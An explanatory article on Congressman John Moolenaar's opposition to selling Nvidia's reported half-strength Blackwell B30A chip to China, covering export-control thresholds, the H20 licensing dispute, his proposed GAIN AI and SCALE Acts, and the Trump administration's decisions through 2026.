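# John Moolenaar's opposition to selling Nvidia's Blackwell-based B30A chip to China

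## The H20 licensing dispute and the reported B30A chip

The B30A is the reported working name of an AI chip that Nvidia was developing in 2025 for sale in China, based on Blackwell, its newest chip generation at the time. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the processors on which AI developers train and run large models. Reuters described the B30A on 19 August 2025 in a story that BNN Bloomberg ran as *Nvidia working on new AI chip for China that outperforms the H20*. Under US rules, Nvidia needs a government licence to sell a chip that powerful to China. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, urged the Trump administration not to grant one. The dispute grew out of an earlier one over the H20, an older chip with far less computing power. Moolenaar had objected that summer when the administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales.

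John Moolenaar, who represents Michigan's second district, chairs the House select committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party (the Select Committee). He took over in April 2024 from Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin, who had left Congress, according to Roll Call's *China committee eyes supply chain, biotech as Moolenaar takes helm* (2024). In February 2025 Speaker Johnson's office (2025) announced that Moolenaar would remain chair through the 119th Congress, which runs to January 2027. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2025) quotes the committee's remit as "policy recommendations on countering the economic, technological, security, and ideological threats" from the party. Its *Rules of the Select Committee* allow it to hold hearings, publish reports and issue subpoenas. It has no legislative jurisdiction, as the news site NOTUS notes, so it cannot move a bill towards a vote. A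 bill that Moolenaar introduces has to go through another committee, which for export controls is usually Foreign Affairs. The Select Committee also has no part in licensing. Moolenaar's influence over the B30A came from being a senior member of the president's party with investigators and a public platform.

### How the limits and licences work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues export licences. It keeps a list of goods that need one, and advanced AI chips have their own entry, 3A090. Listed goods can still be exported if BIS approves the exporter's application. BIS can also refuse the application or approve it with conditions on quantity and buyer.

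The entry, as it stood in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), uses two measures. Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Many chips can work at several bit lengths and perform more operations per second at shorter ones. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) explains that the highest product counts for these chips. The H20 can perform 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor silicon in square millimetres.

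A data-centre chip needs a licence for China if its TPP is 4,800 or more, whatever its density. Below 4,800, it needs one if its TPP is at least 2,400 and its density at least 1.6, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 3.2. Chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 are in the most tightly controlled class, for which the licence requirement is worldwide.

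BIS added the density test in 2023 because Nvidia had designed chips to avoid the previous rules. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS controlled Nvidia's A100 and H100 in October 2022. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, which escaped the controls because they had a slower link between chips (400 gigabytes per second instead of 600). A year later BIS controlled those too, by measuring TPP and density instead of relying on link speed. Without a density test, a company could also split one large chip into several small ones, each under the TPP limit, and wire them together.

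Chipmakers can still design to any fixed threshold. Nvidia's H20, announced in November 2023, has a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. It exceeds the 1,600 threshold, but that one applies only at a density of 3.2 or more. The H20's density is about 2.9 (2,368 divided by 814) because it uses the large processor die of Nvidia's Hopper generation, about 814 square millimetres, with much of its computing capacity removed.

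The H20 is slow only at calculation. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire explains that training a model takes enormous amounts of calculation, which TPP measures. Running a finished model (inference) often depends more on memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between the chip and its memory, because the chip must repeatedly read the model's stored parameters to produce its output. The 2023 limits on processors did not restrict bandwidth, and Nvidia gave the H20 fast memory. When Nvidia's new range for China appeared, the research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that one of the chips would run language models over 20% faster than the banned H100.

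### The H20 from April to October 2025

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that Nvidia made a million H20s in 2024. On 9 April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to send the chip to China, although the H20 was under every limit on the list. BIS can impose such a requirement on a single company by sending it what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, neither of which the TPP limits restricted. The filing gave the government's reason as the risk that the chips might end up in a supercomputer in China.

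Chip designers adjusted again to the new bandwidth threshold. The Reuters story on BNN Bloomberg put that threshold at 1.4 terabytes per second and described another chip for China, the RTX6000D, with a bandwidth just under it, at 1,398 gigabytes per second.

The April measure was formally a licence requirement, though much of the press called it a ban. Nvidia had no licences and wrote the business off. Nellis and Freifeld, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, reported for Reuters that the company first expected charges of $5.5 billion. Nvidia (2025) eventually recorded a smaller charge of $4.5 billion, for unsold stock and purchase commitments, in the quarter to 27 April. It had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s before the letter arrived and could not ship another $2.5 billion. For the following quarter it forecast total revenue of $45 billion, after losing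 about $8 billion in H20 sales, or roughly 15% of what it would otherwise have taken in.

In July the administration reversed itself and said Nvidia could sell the H20 again, and Moolenaar protested in a letter that month. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, said this was not a "free-for-all sale". Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported him as saying that BIS would still weigh the benefits and drawbacks of every application, and that he expected restrictions on military and intelligence buyers to be considered.

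BIS approved the sales in August on terms with no obvious precedent. Nvidia and AMD, whose MI308 chip had come under the same restriction, would give the US government 15% of the proceeds from China. In a quarter with $4.6 billion of H20 sales, like the one cut short in April, Nvidia would have owed about $690 million. The Congressional Research Service identified two possible legal obstacles. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control statute forbids BIS to charge fees for considering or issuing a licence. The briefing left open whether either ban applied, which depended on facts about the arrangement that were still emerging.

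By then Nvidia had American permission to sell the H20, but Beijing was discouraging purchases. Chinese state media had alleged that Nvidia's chips posed a security risk, and officials had cautioned technology companies about buying the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Nvidia had ordered a halt to H20 production after the Chinese directive on purchases. In September China's market regulator announced that Nvidia had violated the terms of a 2020 antitrust review, and the authorities effectively blacklisted the RTX6000D as well. In late October, *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025) described a Chinese ban on purchases of both chips.

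Beijing's reasons for turning away chips that its companies wanted are uncertain. Adamson and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, say it may have wanted to steer buyers towards Chinese chips or to build leverage to obtain the B30A. McGuire calls the refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", arguing that Chinese firms were too short of computing power to do without the H20 for any other reason. McGuire infers this from the shortage rather than from anything Chinese officials said, but the timing fits, since reports of a better chip were circulating in the same weeks.

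### The B30A as reported

Reuters attributed its description of the B30A to two unnamed people briefed on Nvidia's plans. The flagship Blackwell product, the B300, joins two processor dies in one package. The B30A would have a single die and probably half the B300's raw computing power. Like the H20, it would have high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor for speed, and NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. The specifications were not final. Nvidia hoped to send samples to Chinese customers as early as September, but said only that it evaluates "a variety of products" for its roadmap. President Trump had said the week before that he might allow sales of a reduced version of Blackwell.

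Nvidia never published specifications for the B30A, so every figure for it is an estimate, based largely on the report that the chip would be half a B300. Adamson and colleagues, who argued against the sale, reasoned that because a B300 has two dies and eight stacks of memory, a B30A with one die and four stacks would deliver half as much on every measure. They thought the design made commercial sense because Nvidia would have little to redesign and could shift production between the two chips depending on the licensing decision. They also acknowledged that Nvidia might instead disable part of a full Blackwell chip, or ship something different from what the press had described. The reported price was about $22,500, compared with $53,000 for a B300.

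| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia B30A (estimate) | 30,000 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia B300 | 60,000 | 8.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | about 3.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,032 | 3.2 |

The H100's TPP is calculated the same way as the H20's, by multiplying its 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second by 8. Its bandwidth is calculated from that of its successor, the H200, which is 40% higher at 4.8 terabytes per second. Trade publications have listed the H20's bandwidth as 4.0 terabytes per second since its launch. The figures for the 910C, the strongest Chinese chip of 2025, come from Reuters' *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* (2025). *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study by engineers at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen who work with the hardware, gives nearly the same figures. It lists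 378.9 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 1.6 terabytes per second for each of the chip's two dies. Doubling both figures and multiplying the operations by 16 gives a TPP of about 12,125, within 1% of the Reuters number, and a bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second.

Two ratios recur in the argument over the B30A, both based on its estimated TPP of 30,000. The claim that the chip exceeds the export threshold by more than 18 times comes from dividing that figure by 1,600, which gives 18.75. The 1,600 limit applies because of the chip's performance density. A chip with a TPP of 30,000 would need more than 5,000 square millimetres of processor silicon to get below the density threshold of 5.92, and the largest single die that current equipment can print is around 860 square millimetres. The B30A would also break the 4,800 limit that applies regardless of density, with a TPP a little over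 six times that limit.

The second ratio, 30,000 to 2,368, makes the B30A more than 12 times as powerful as the H20 by the regulation's measure, but it somewhat overstates the newer chip's advantage. Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, and the B300 reaches its TPP of 60,000 only in that mode. At 8 bits its TPP is 40,000, which would give the B30A 20,000, or about eight times the H20's figure. The Institute for Progress itself judged in December 2025 that most training did not yet use 4-bit arithmetic. The B30A's estimated memory bandwidth is the same as the H20's, so the new chip would have brought China little improvement per unit for the parts of inference limited by memory bandwidth.

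The B30A has 2.5 times the TPP of the 910C, or about 1.7 times at 8 bits, and 25% more bandwidth. (Adamson and colleagues give 2.2 times for TPP, which does not fit the 12,032 in the table.) The practical gap was probably wider than the 8-bit figure. McGuire cites researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, who found that the 910C performed only 60% as well as the H100, although it has 76% of the H100's TPP.

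## Moolenaar's case against selling a reduced Blackwell chip

Moolenaar made most of his case when the dispute was still over the H20. He argued that Washington should judge any chip for China against what Chinese companies could mass-produce themselves, and that even the H20 was too good by that standard. The B30A, with more than 12 times the H20's processing power, would fail by a wider margin, but Moolenaar mostly didn't make that argument explicitly. He never mentions Blackwell or the B30A in his two main letters of 2025, and he refers to "the latest advanced AI chips" in his best-known remark on the subject, from late October.

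### The July letter

On 18 July 2025, days after Nvidia announced that it would apply to resume H20 sales, Moolenaar protested in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (House Select Committee on China, 2025). He argued that the H20 should be compared with chips "domestically available at a relevant scale in the Chinese market", because the controls exist to stop China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), from developing advanced AI. Public discussion had centred on how the H20 compared with other American chips, which he called "the wrong comparison".

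Moolenaar wrote that the H20 "significantly outperforms anything" Chinese chipmakers could produce, particularly in high-bandwidth memory. His claim holds for memory bandwidth, where the H20 beats Huawei's Ascend 910C by a quarter, but not for processing power, where the 910C has five times the H20's TPP. His point about scale is stronger. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had estimated that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, while Moolenaar put American companies' deployments that year at over 14 million. Huawei could not make enough chips to replace the H20, so he thought it unlikely that refusing to sell it would simply shift Chinese demand to domestic chips.

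Moolenaar also described what Chinese companies had already done with H20s. A Select Committee report of April 2025 had concluded that the chips directly enabled DeepSeek to develop R1, a reasoning model that relies heavily on inference. He alleged that Chinese firms were also building supercomputers from H20s, which a US rule prohibits. His example was Tencent, which had reportedly trained Hunyuan-Large on the chips. About 4,550 H20s make a supercomputer under the US definition, and Moolenaar, citing an analysis by the Institute for Progress, inferred that the project "almost certainly" needed a cluster that large.

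Moolenaar had supported the April ban but did not ask Lutnick to restore it, which Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* calls interesting. He asked for a "floating technical benchmark" slightly above current Chinese capability. He also asked for a briefing by 8 August on how many H20s would go to China, who would get them and what the PLA could gain if buyers diverted them.

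In two speeches on 22 July he conceded part of the case for selling. Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA's AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025) reports that he agreed H20 sales spread American technology as the global standard and earned money for the next generation of chips. But he thought it more important to keep American hardware out of the Chinese military. In remarks carried by New Kerala, he said that "when, not if, these chips are diverted to a PLA supercomputer", they would substantially improve its ability to run advanced models.

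In August, Moolenaar separately objected to the administration's 15% share of H20 revenue. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Trump draws GOP criticism on Nvidia AI chip deal* (2025), he questioned its legal basis and warned against a precedent that "incentivizes the Government to grant licenses". A government that earns money from each licence has a reason to approve sales that its security officials would otherwise refuse, and that reason is stronger for more expensive chips.

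### The rolling technical threshold

On 25 August, six days after Reuters described the B30A, Moolenaar developed his floating benchmark into a detailed proposal in a second letter to Lutnick, also published by the House Select Committee on China (2025). He called it a rolling technical threshold. Under it, American companies could sell China only chips with "up to a marginal improvement" over the best chip China could make at a commercially relevant scale. BIS would use an annual intelligence assessment of Chinese chipmaking to set limits on TPP, performance density, link speed and memory bandwidth.

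Moolenaar came closest to answering the B30A plan in the same letter, where he rejected any limit tied to America's own chips, such as selling China a chip with "a 50% reduction from the leading edge". Trump had suggested a reduction of 30% to 50% earlier that month, and Reuters had reported a chip with half the power of a B300. Moolenaar was probably responding to one or both, though he mentions neither. His rule also avoids a flaw in percentage limits, which let China buy better chips every time Nvidia improves its best one, even if Chinese chipmakers have made no progress.

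A limit on each chip would not stop China from buying large numbers of permitted chips, which Moolenaar called "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". He therefore proposed capping China's aggregate compute at 10% of America's, counting both Chinese-made chips and imports. BIS could then refuse a licence based on how much compute the order would add to that total.

Moolenaar wanted the same technical limit for chips that Chinese customers rent from American cloud companies. Renting a chip abroad gives a developer much the same computing power as owning it, which he described as a loophole in the existing controls. He preferred controlled renting to an outright ban because cloud providers can check who their customers are, log each job, and turn away military users or anyone trying to train a frontier model.

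In the August letter, Moolenaar also expanded a commercial argument that had been only a small part of the July letter. He wrote that selling China chips even moderately better than its own would hurt American companies that rent out computing power or develop models, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. On this view, Nvidia would gain from a sale partly at the expense of its American customers, who compete with Chinese AI companies. He also asked that American firms get priority over Chinese ones when chips are scarce.

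### The October post and the B30A

On 29 October Trump said he might discuss Nvidia's "super-duper" Blackwell chip with Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, the next day. Moolenaar responded on X that a sale "would be akin (to) giving Iran weapons grade uranium" (Freifeld, 2025, *Republican lawmaker says don't give China Nvidia's Blackwell chip*). He said he had told the administration that "we cannot sell the latest advanced AI chips to our country's primary adversary", and that the chips should go to American companies.

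The timing makes clear that he meant Blackwell. It is less clear from the quoted words whether a half-strength version counts as one of "the latest advanced AI chips". Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, whom Freifeld interviewed for the same story, said that the B30A was Nvidia's best chip in different packaging, which supports counting it. He said China could buy twice as many and get the same result at about the same price. The reported prices support this, since two B30As would cost $45,000 and one B300 $53,000.

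Moolenaar has never proposed a total ban in his letters or bills, though his uranium comparison sounds like a call for one. The comparison fits his threshold better if the emphasis is on "weapons grade", because reactor fuel is also uranium, but less enriched. Later, in a television interview that the House Select Committee on China released in November 2026 (*ICYMI*, 2026), he placed "the Blackwells, the Rubins" (Rubin is the generation after Blackwell) among the "crown jewels" that the United States must protect. He added that "we have to differentiate between types of chips".

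Most of Moolenaar's July argument against the H20 also applies to the B30A. If Chinese companies pass American chips to the PLA, they can do so with either model. Moolenaar added evidence about the link between Chinese companies and the PLA in a January 2026 letter on Nvidia's help to DeepSeek. Huawei's low output is equally relevant to both chips. The main difference is that the H20 beat Huawei's 910C only on memory bandwidth, whereas the B30A would have beaten it on processing power too. Someone who thought Moolenaar was exaggerating the threat from the H20 could therefore still accept his argument against the B30A.

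His other aim, keeping China dependent on American hardware, is harder to defend. Beijing may refuse to stay dependent, and then the sales would help Chinese AI developers for a few years without holding back Chinese chipmakers. Beijing was still discouraging H20 purchases when Trump and Xi met, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn't Cover Blackwell* (2025). Moolenaar had responded to such reports in August by saying that Chinese developers would have no workable alternative "for the foreseeable future", citing a Financial Times report that DeepSeek had failed to train its next model on Huawei chips. This is good evidence that China needed American chips in 2025, but it does little to show whether a government that wants its own chip industry will keep buying them once it has a choice. The possibility that it won't gives supporters of strict controls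 a reason to oppose any sales.

### The GAIN AI Act

Moolenaar first put the priority for American buyers into a bill, the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, which he unveiled on 30 October with Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the Select Committee. Trump had described his talks with Xi hours earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Export Controls Backed by House After Trump-Xi Talks* (2025). In Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill aims to protect America's leadership in AI chips*, Moolenaar calls the bill "an America First Chip Policy in action".

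The U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) would require a company seeking a licence to sell an advanced chip to China to certify that it had given American buyers a right of first refusal, by advertising the chips for at least 15 days and giving preference to any American buyer who accepted the same terms. The company would also have to certify that it had no backlog of American orders for that chip or a comparable one, and that it could not reasonably foresee the export causing a backlog or cutting production capacity for American customers in the next 12 months. BIS would have to deny any application without the certificate.

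The bill set no ceiling on performance, so BIS could still have licensed a B30A that no American company wanted. But in a shortage, Nvidia would have struggled to certify its applications, because each processor die used in a B30A for China would probably be one fewer for B300s for American customers. The H20 would also have needed a certificate, because the bill covered any data-centre chip with memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more.

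Moolenaar had earlier offered the measure in the U.S. House of Representatives as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Senate included a version in its defence bill in October but the House did not, according to Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence*, which opposes the measure on the grounds that it would undermine the global market for American chips. Negotiators left the measure out of the final text in early December, which Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) calls a massive lobbying win for Nvidia. The White House had also opposed the measure, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*.

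### The SCALE Act

In April 2026 Moolenaar introduced the rolling threshold as a bill, the Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act. The *SCALE Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) replaces the loose terms of the August letter with numbers and halves the cap on aggregate compute.

| | August 2025 letter | SCALE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for one chip | Marginal improvement on China's best | 110% of China's best |
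| Chinese chips that count | Made at a commercially relevant scale | Made in volumes able to meet 25% of demand |
| China's aggregate compute | 10% of America's | 5% of America's |
| Rented chips | Same limit as sales | Same limit as sales, and counted in the aggregate |
| No Chinese chip qualifies | No rule given | Commerce denies all applications |

The limits apply to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and some other countries as a group, but a chip counts as indigenous only if it is made in China. Commerce would publish its measures of Chinese chips within 180 days and set the first limit within a year. It would deny applications that exceed the 110% limit, and would presume denial for those that exceed the 5% cap but could make exceptions.

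Meeting the limits would not entitle a company to a licence, since the bill states that nothing in it directs Commerce to approve sales. The exporter would also have to certify that the sale would not delay American orders, and that the total processing power of the chips it sent abroad was no more than half that of the same model shipped to American customers. The second condition would rule out a chip made only for China, as the H20 was, so Nvidia would have had to sell the B30A in the United States too.

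Moolenaar said the SCALE Act would ensure that American companies "never sell the best chips in the world to China" (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards*, 2026). He was still promoting it in June. In December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach three other chip bills to the defence package (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would block Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months.

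### The 110% rule applied to the H20 and the B30A

The Ascend 910C shows how the rule would work. If it counts as China's best, each limit is its performance multiplied by 1.1.

| Metric | Ascend 910C | 110% limit | H20 | B30A (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 12,032 | 13,235 | 2,368 | 30,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.2 | 3.52 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The B30A exceeds both limits. Its TPP is nearly 2.3 times what the rule allows, or 1.5 times if Commerce used the chip's lower 8-bit figure of 20,000. The H20 has less than a fifth of the permitted TPP but exceeds the bandwidth limit by about 14%. That would bar the H20 if a chip must pass every metric, which is the natural reading, but the H20 could be allowed if Commerce combined the metrics into a single score. The bill's term for the memory metric, "memory capacity bandwidth", conflates how much data a chip's memory holds with how fast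 the chip can access it.

The limits would rise as Chinese chips improved. For the H20 to fall within them, Huawei would need a chip with a bandwidth of about 3.64 terabytes per second, modestly more than the 910C's. For the B30A, China would need a chip with that extra bandwidth and a TPP of about 27,300, more than double the 910C's.

All this assumes that the 910C counts, and it might not. The bill's definition of indigenous production excludes Chinese designs manufactured abroad, and in December 2025 Moolenaar told Lutnick that Huawei's flagship chip appeared to come from Taiwan and South Korea. The 910C might also fail the volume test. If Huawei's 200,000 chips in 2025 were all 910Cs, and Chinese demand was those chips plus the million H20s that Nvidia reportedly made in 2024, Huawei's share would be 17% by number of chips and 14% by memory bandwidth, both below the required 25%. By TPP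 it would be about 50%, because each 910C has five times the processing power of an H20. The bill does not specify which unit Commerce should use to measure demand.

If the 910C no longer qualified and no other Chinese chip met the volume test, Commerce would have to deny every application for AI hardware, including the B30A, whatever its specifications. The H20 might be exempt unless Commerce designated it, because the bill defines AI hardware by the export control list and the H20 was below the list's limits in 2025. For chips on the list, the bill would become a total ban, which Moolenaar did not ask for in his letters. The ban would also apply when Chinese chipmakers were weakest and American companies had the best chance of creating the dependence he wants.

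## Nvidia's case for selling and what the Trump administration decided

Nvidia, like Moolenaar, wants Chinese developers to depend on American chips, but it argues that tight limits push them towards Huawei instead. Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive, has made this argument in interviews, at company events and before Congress. Trump's officials accepted much of it for weaker chips but rejected it for Blackwell in the autumn of 2025, a decision that still stood in December 2026.

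### Nvidia's argument

Most AI developers write their software for Nvidia chips using CUDA, the company's programming platform, and moving it to another maker's hardware takes a lot of engineering. A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia chips has to do that work for Huawei's, and its fixes can improve Huawei's tools for the next company. Chinese developers also publish many of their models for anyone to download. If they tune those models for Huawei hardware first, users in other countries have a reason to buy Huawei chips too, and Nvidia could lose business in markets that American export controls do not cover. This is the strongest part of Nvidia's case, because developers who have switched may not come back when Washington relaxes its rules.

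In October 2025, Huang said that Nvidia's share of China's advanced chip market had fallen from 95% to zero. At a company conference in Washington on 28 October, he said that a policy that lost America "half of the world's AI developers" would hurt the country in the long term. In early November he told the Financial Times that China would win the AI race. He then softened this in a company statement, saying that China was "nanoseconds behind America" and calling for "winning developers worldwide".

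The fall to zero is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Beijing was discouraging H20 purchases by then. A more permissive American policy might not have won those customers back, unless Beijing was holding out for a better chip, as McGuire suggested.

Huang answered the military objection in a CNN interview in July 2025. He said that China's armed forces would not rely on American chips, because Washington could cut off the supply at any time, and that China already had plenty of computing power of its own. The point about supply is reasonable for new orders and software updates, but it applies less to chips already in China, which would keep working after the supply stopped if nobody could switch them off remotely. In August Huang assured Beijing that the H20 "has no security backdoors", according to Kurtenbach (2025), in *‘It’s up to, of course, the United States government’*.

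Huang made that assurance in Taiwan on 22 August, three days after the first report of the B30A. Asked about the new chip, he said he was offering China "the follow-on to H20", but that the US government would decide and it was "too soon to know" the result. His general argument is a better case for selling a strong chip than a weak one. The H20 had much less processing power than Huawei's 910C, so it gave developers who train models little reason to stay with Nvidia.

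Blackwell exports to China were potentially worth tens of billions of dollars to Nvidia, according to *Trump officials torpedoed Nvidia's push to export AI chips to China* (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, 2025). That financial interest is a reason to check the company's claims, though it does not make them wrong.

Huang moved towards his critics on one point, at least in principle, when he told the Senate Banking Committee that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). The GAIN AI Act would have written a similar priority into law, and Nvidia had lobbied against it a year earlier. Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who led the bill in the Senate, challenged Huang on this at the hearing. Huang replied that he did not remember calling the bill harmful to the United States and did not know its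 details, according to the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026).

### The administration's arguments for selling weaker chips

Senior officials gave three different justifications for selling the H20 to China in the summer of 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China already had equivalent chips, which implies that the sale would add little. Lutnick said the United States should stay one step ahead of what China could build, so that Chinese developers would keep buying American chips. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that refusing to sell would create demand for Huawei's chips.

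These arguments lead to different limits. Bessent's would let Nvidia sell chips up to the level of the best Chinese chip, which would rule out the B30A because its estimated TPP is 2.5 times that of the 910C. Sacks's sets no obvious limit, because a better American chip takes more business from Huawei. Lutnick's depends on how far ahead of Chinese chips the American chip may be. His principle is close to Moolenaar's rolling threshold, though Moolenaar wanted the lead to be marginal.

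Lutnick also ranked chips against other American ones, the approach that Moolenaar rejected in his August letter. In a CNBC interview that Kurtenbach quotes, Lutnick said that the United States does not sell China its best, second-best or third-best chips, and that "fourth best is where we've come out". Selling the B30A would have been hard to justify by this standard too, since its estimated TPP was higher than that of both the H100 and the H200.

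Bessent described the H20 controls as leverage in talks with Beijing, and Lutnick linked their removal to Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets. If chip licences were partly a bargaining tool, no one could fully predict from a technical test which chips the administration would approve.

### The B30A decision

On 11 August 2025 Trump told reporters that he might let Nvidia sell China a Blackwell chip "somewhat enhanced in a negative way", with 30% to 50% taken off. On 29 October he said he might raise Blackwell with Xi, which prompted Moolenaar's uranium post. After meeting Xi the next day, Trump said they had discussed Nvidia's access to China in general but not approval of Blackwell sales, and that Beijing would be talking to Nvidia, Bloomberg Government reported.

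In a CBS interview broadcast on 2 November, Trump said the United States would keep the most advanced chips for itself. Two days later his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said Blackwell was "not something we're interested in selling to China at this time".

None of these on-the-record statements mentions the B30A. Leavitt's covers it if a half-strength Blackwell counts as a Blackwell. But Trump had suggested in August that a reduced version might be acceptable even though the full one was not.

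Unnamed officials told Wei and colleagues that Trump had wanted to discuss Huang's request with Xi, but that his advisers talked him out of it shortly before the meeting. They said that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Trump the sales would threaten national security by strengthening China's AI data centres, and that Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, and Lutnick also opposed them. Lutnick's position was consistent with his defence of the H20 if he thought that Blackwell was more than one step ahead.

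The only report specifically about the B30A also relied on unnamed sources. The Information reported on 6 November that the White House had told other agencies it would not let Nvidia sell the chip. It also reported that Nvidia had already given samples to several Chinese customers and was reworking the design, hoping the administration would reconsider. The next day, Huang said publicly that there were no active discussions about selling Blackwell to China and that Nvidia had no plans to ship anything there.

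The officials quoted by Wei and colleagues may have wanted to present the outcome as a victory for their side, but their account fits what Trump and Leavitt said in public. Huang's remarks fit The Information's report. BIS does not publish its decisions on individual licences, so neither account can be checked against a public refusal, and it is unclear whether Nvidia ever formally applied.

The officials who described the decision credited Trump's advisers, who had direct access to the president and their own reasons to object. Moolenaar may have added to the pressure, since he had told the administration his view and his post appeared the day before the meeting, but no public evidence shows that he caused the outcome.

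That November, Bessent suggested the refusal might be temporary. He called Blackwell the "crown jewel" of Nvidia's range but said China might be able to buy it in a year or two, once Nvidia had several better products. Leavitt's phrase "at this time" also left open the possibility of later sales.

### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the US government. He excluded Blackwell and Rubin chips. The H200 belongs to the older Hopper generation, but its total processing performance (TPP) is 6.7 times the H20's.

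BIS wrote the decision into its rules in January 2026. It had previously presumed that it would deny licences for chips this powerful, but it now reviews applications case by case for chips below two limits.

| Metric | Limit for case-by-case review | H200 | B30A (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | Below 21,000 | 15,832 | 30,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Below 6.5 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

The B30A meets the bandwidth limit but exceeds the limit on total processing performance (TPP) because of its 4-bit figure. Its 8-bit estimate of 20,000 is under the limit, so a version without the 4-bit mode might have qualified for review, if the estimates are right. Qualifying would not have guaranteed a licence, and Trump had ruled out Blackwell by name.

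An exporter also has to show that the chip is available in the United States and that sales to China will not delay American orders or take production capacity from them. For each chip model, the total processing power it ships to China can be no more than half of what it ships to American customers, a limit that Moolenaar later put in the SCALE Act. Banks's office says the rule incorporated the core principles of the GAIN AI Act, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

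The rule also requires a laboratory in the United States to test the chips before they go to China. The chips are mostly made in Taiwan, and the government collects its 25% as a tariff when they enter the United States. Charging an import tariff may avoid the constitutional problem with the 15% arrangement for the H20.

The administration kept Blackwell out of China, as Moolenaar wanted, but approved the H200, which his own standard would exclude. Measured against the Ascend 910C, the H200 exceeds the SCALE Act's 110% limit by about 20% on total processing performance (TPP) and 36% on memory bandwidth.

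The sales did not restore Nvidia's old position in China. Nvidia made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. That was about half of what it had earned from the H20 in the quarter when Washington cut off sales. In November it said it had stopped selling licensed H200s, and it told investors to expect no revenue from China.

### Chinese companies buying outside China

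Chinese companies may not have needed the B30A to get Blackwell chips. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that officials were worried in June 2026 that firms such as Alibaba could legally buy servers with full-strength Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. The loophole opened after the administration revised its export rules in May 2025. So when the government refused to let China buy the half-strength B30A in November 2025, its rules may already have let Chinese companies buy the full-strength version abroad.

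The administration issued guidance in June to close the gap, but chips may already have moved by then. A Chinese company could also rent computing power from a data centre abroad, the loophole Moolenaar had raised in August 2025. In November 2026 the Commerce Department adopted a rule that Al-Eqtisadiah describes as a first step towards blocking Chinese companies' access to clusters large enough to train advanced models.

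### The November 2026 inquiry into Nvidia

The US government suspects Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner based in Singapore, of helping China obtain restricted chips. In November 2026 news organisations reported a past relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Jensen Huang left his post, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later.

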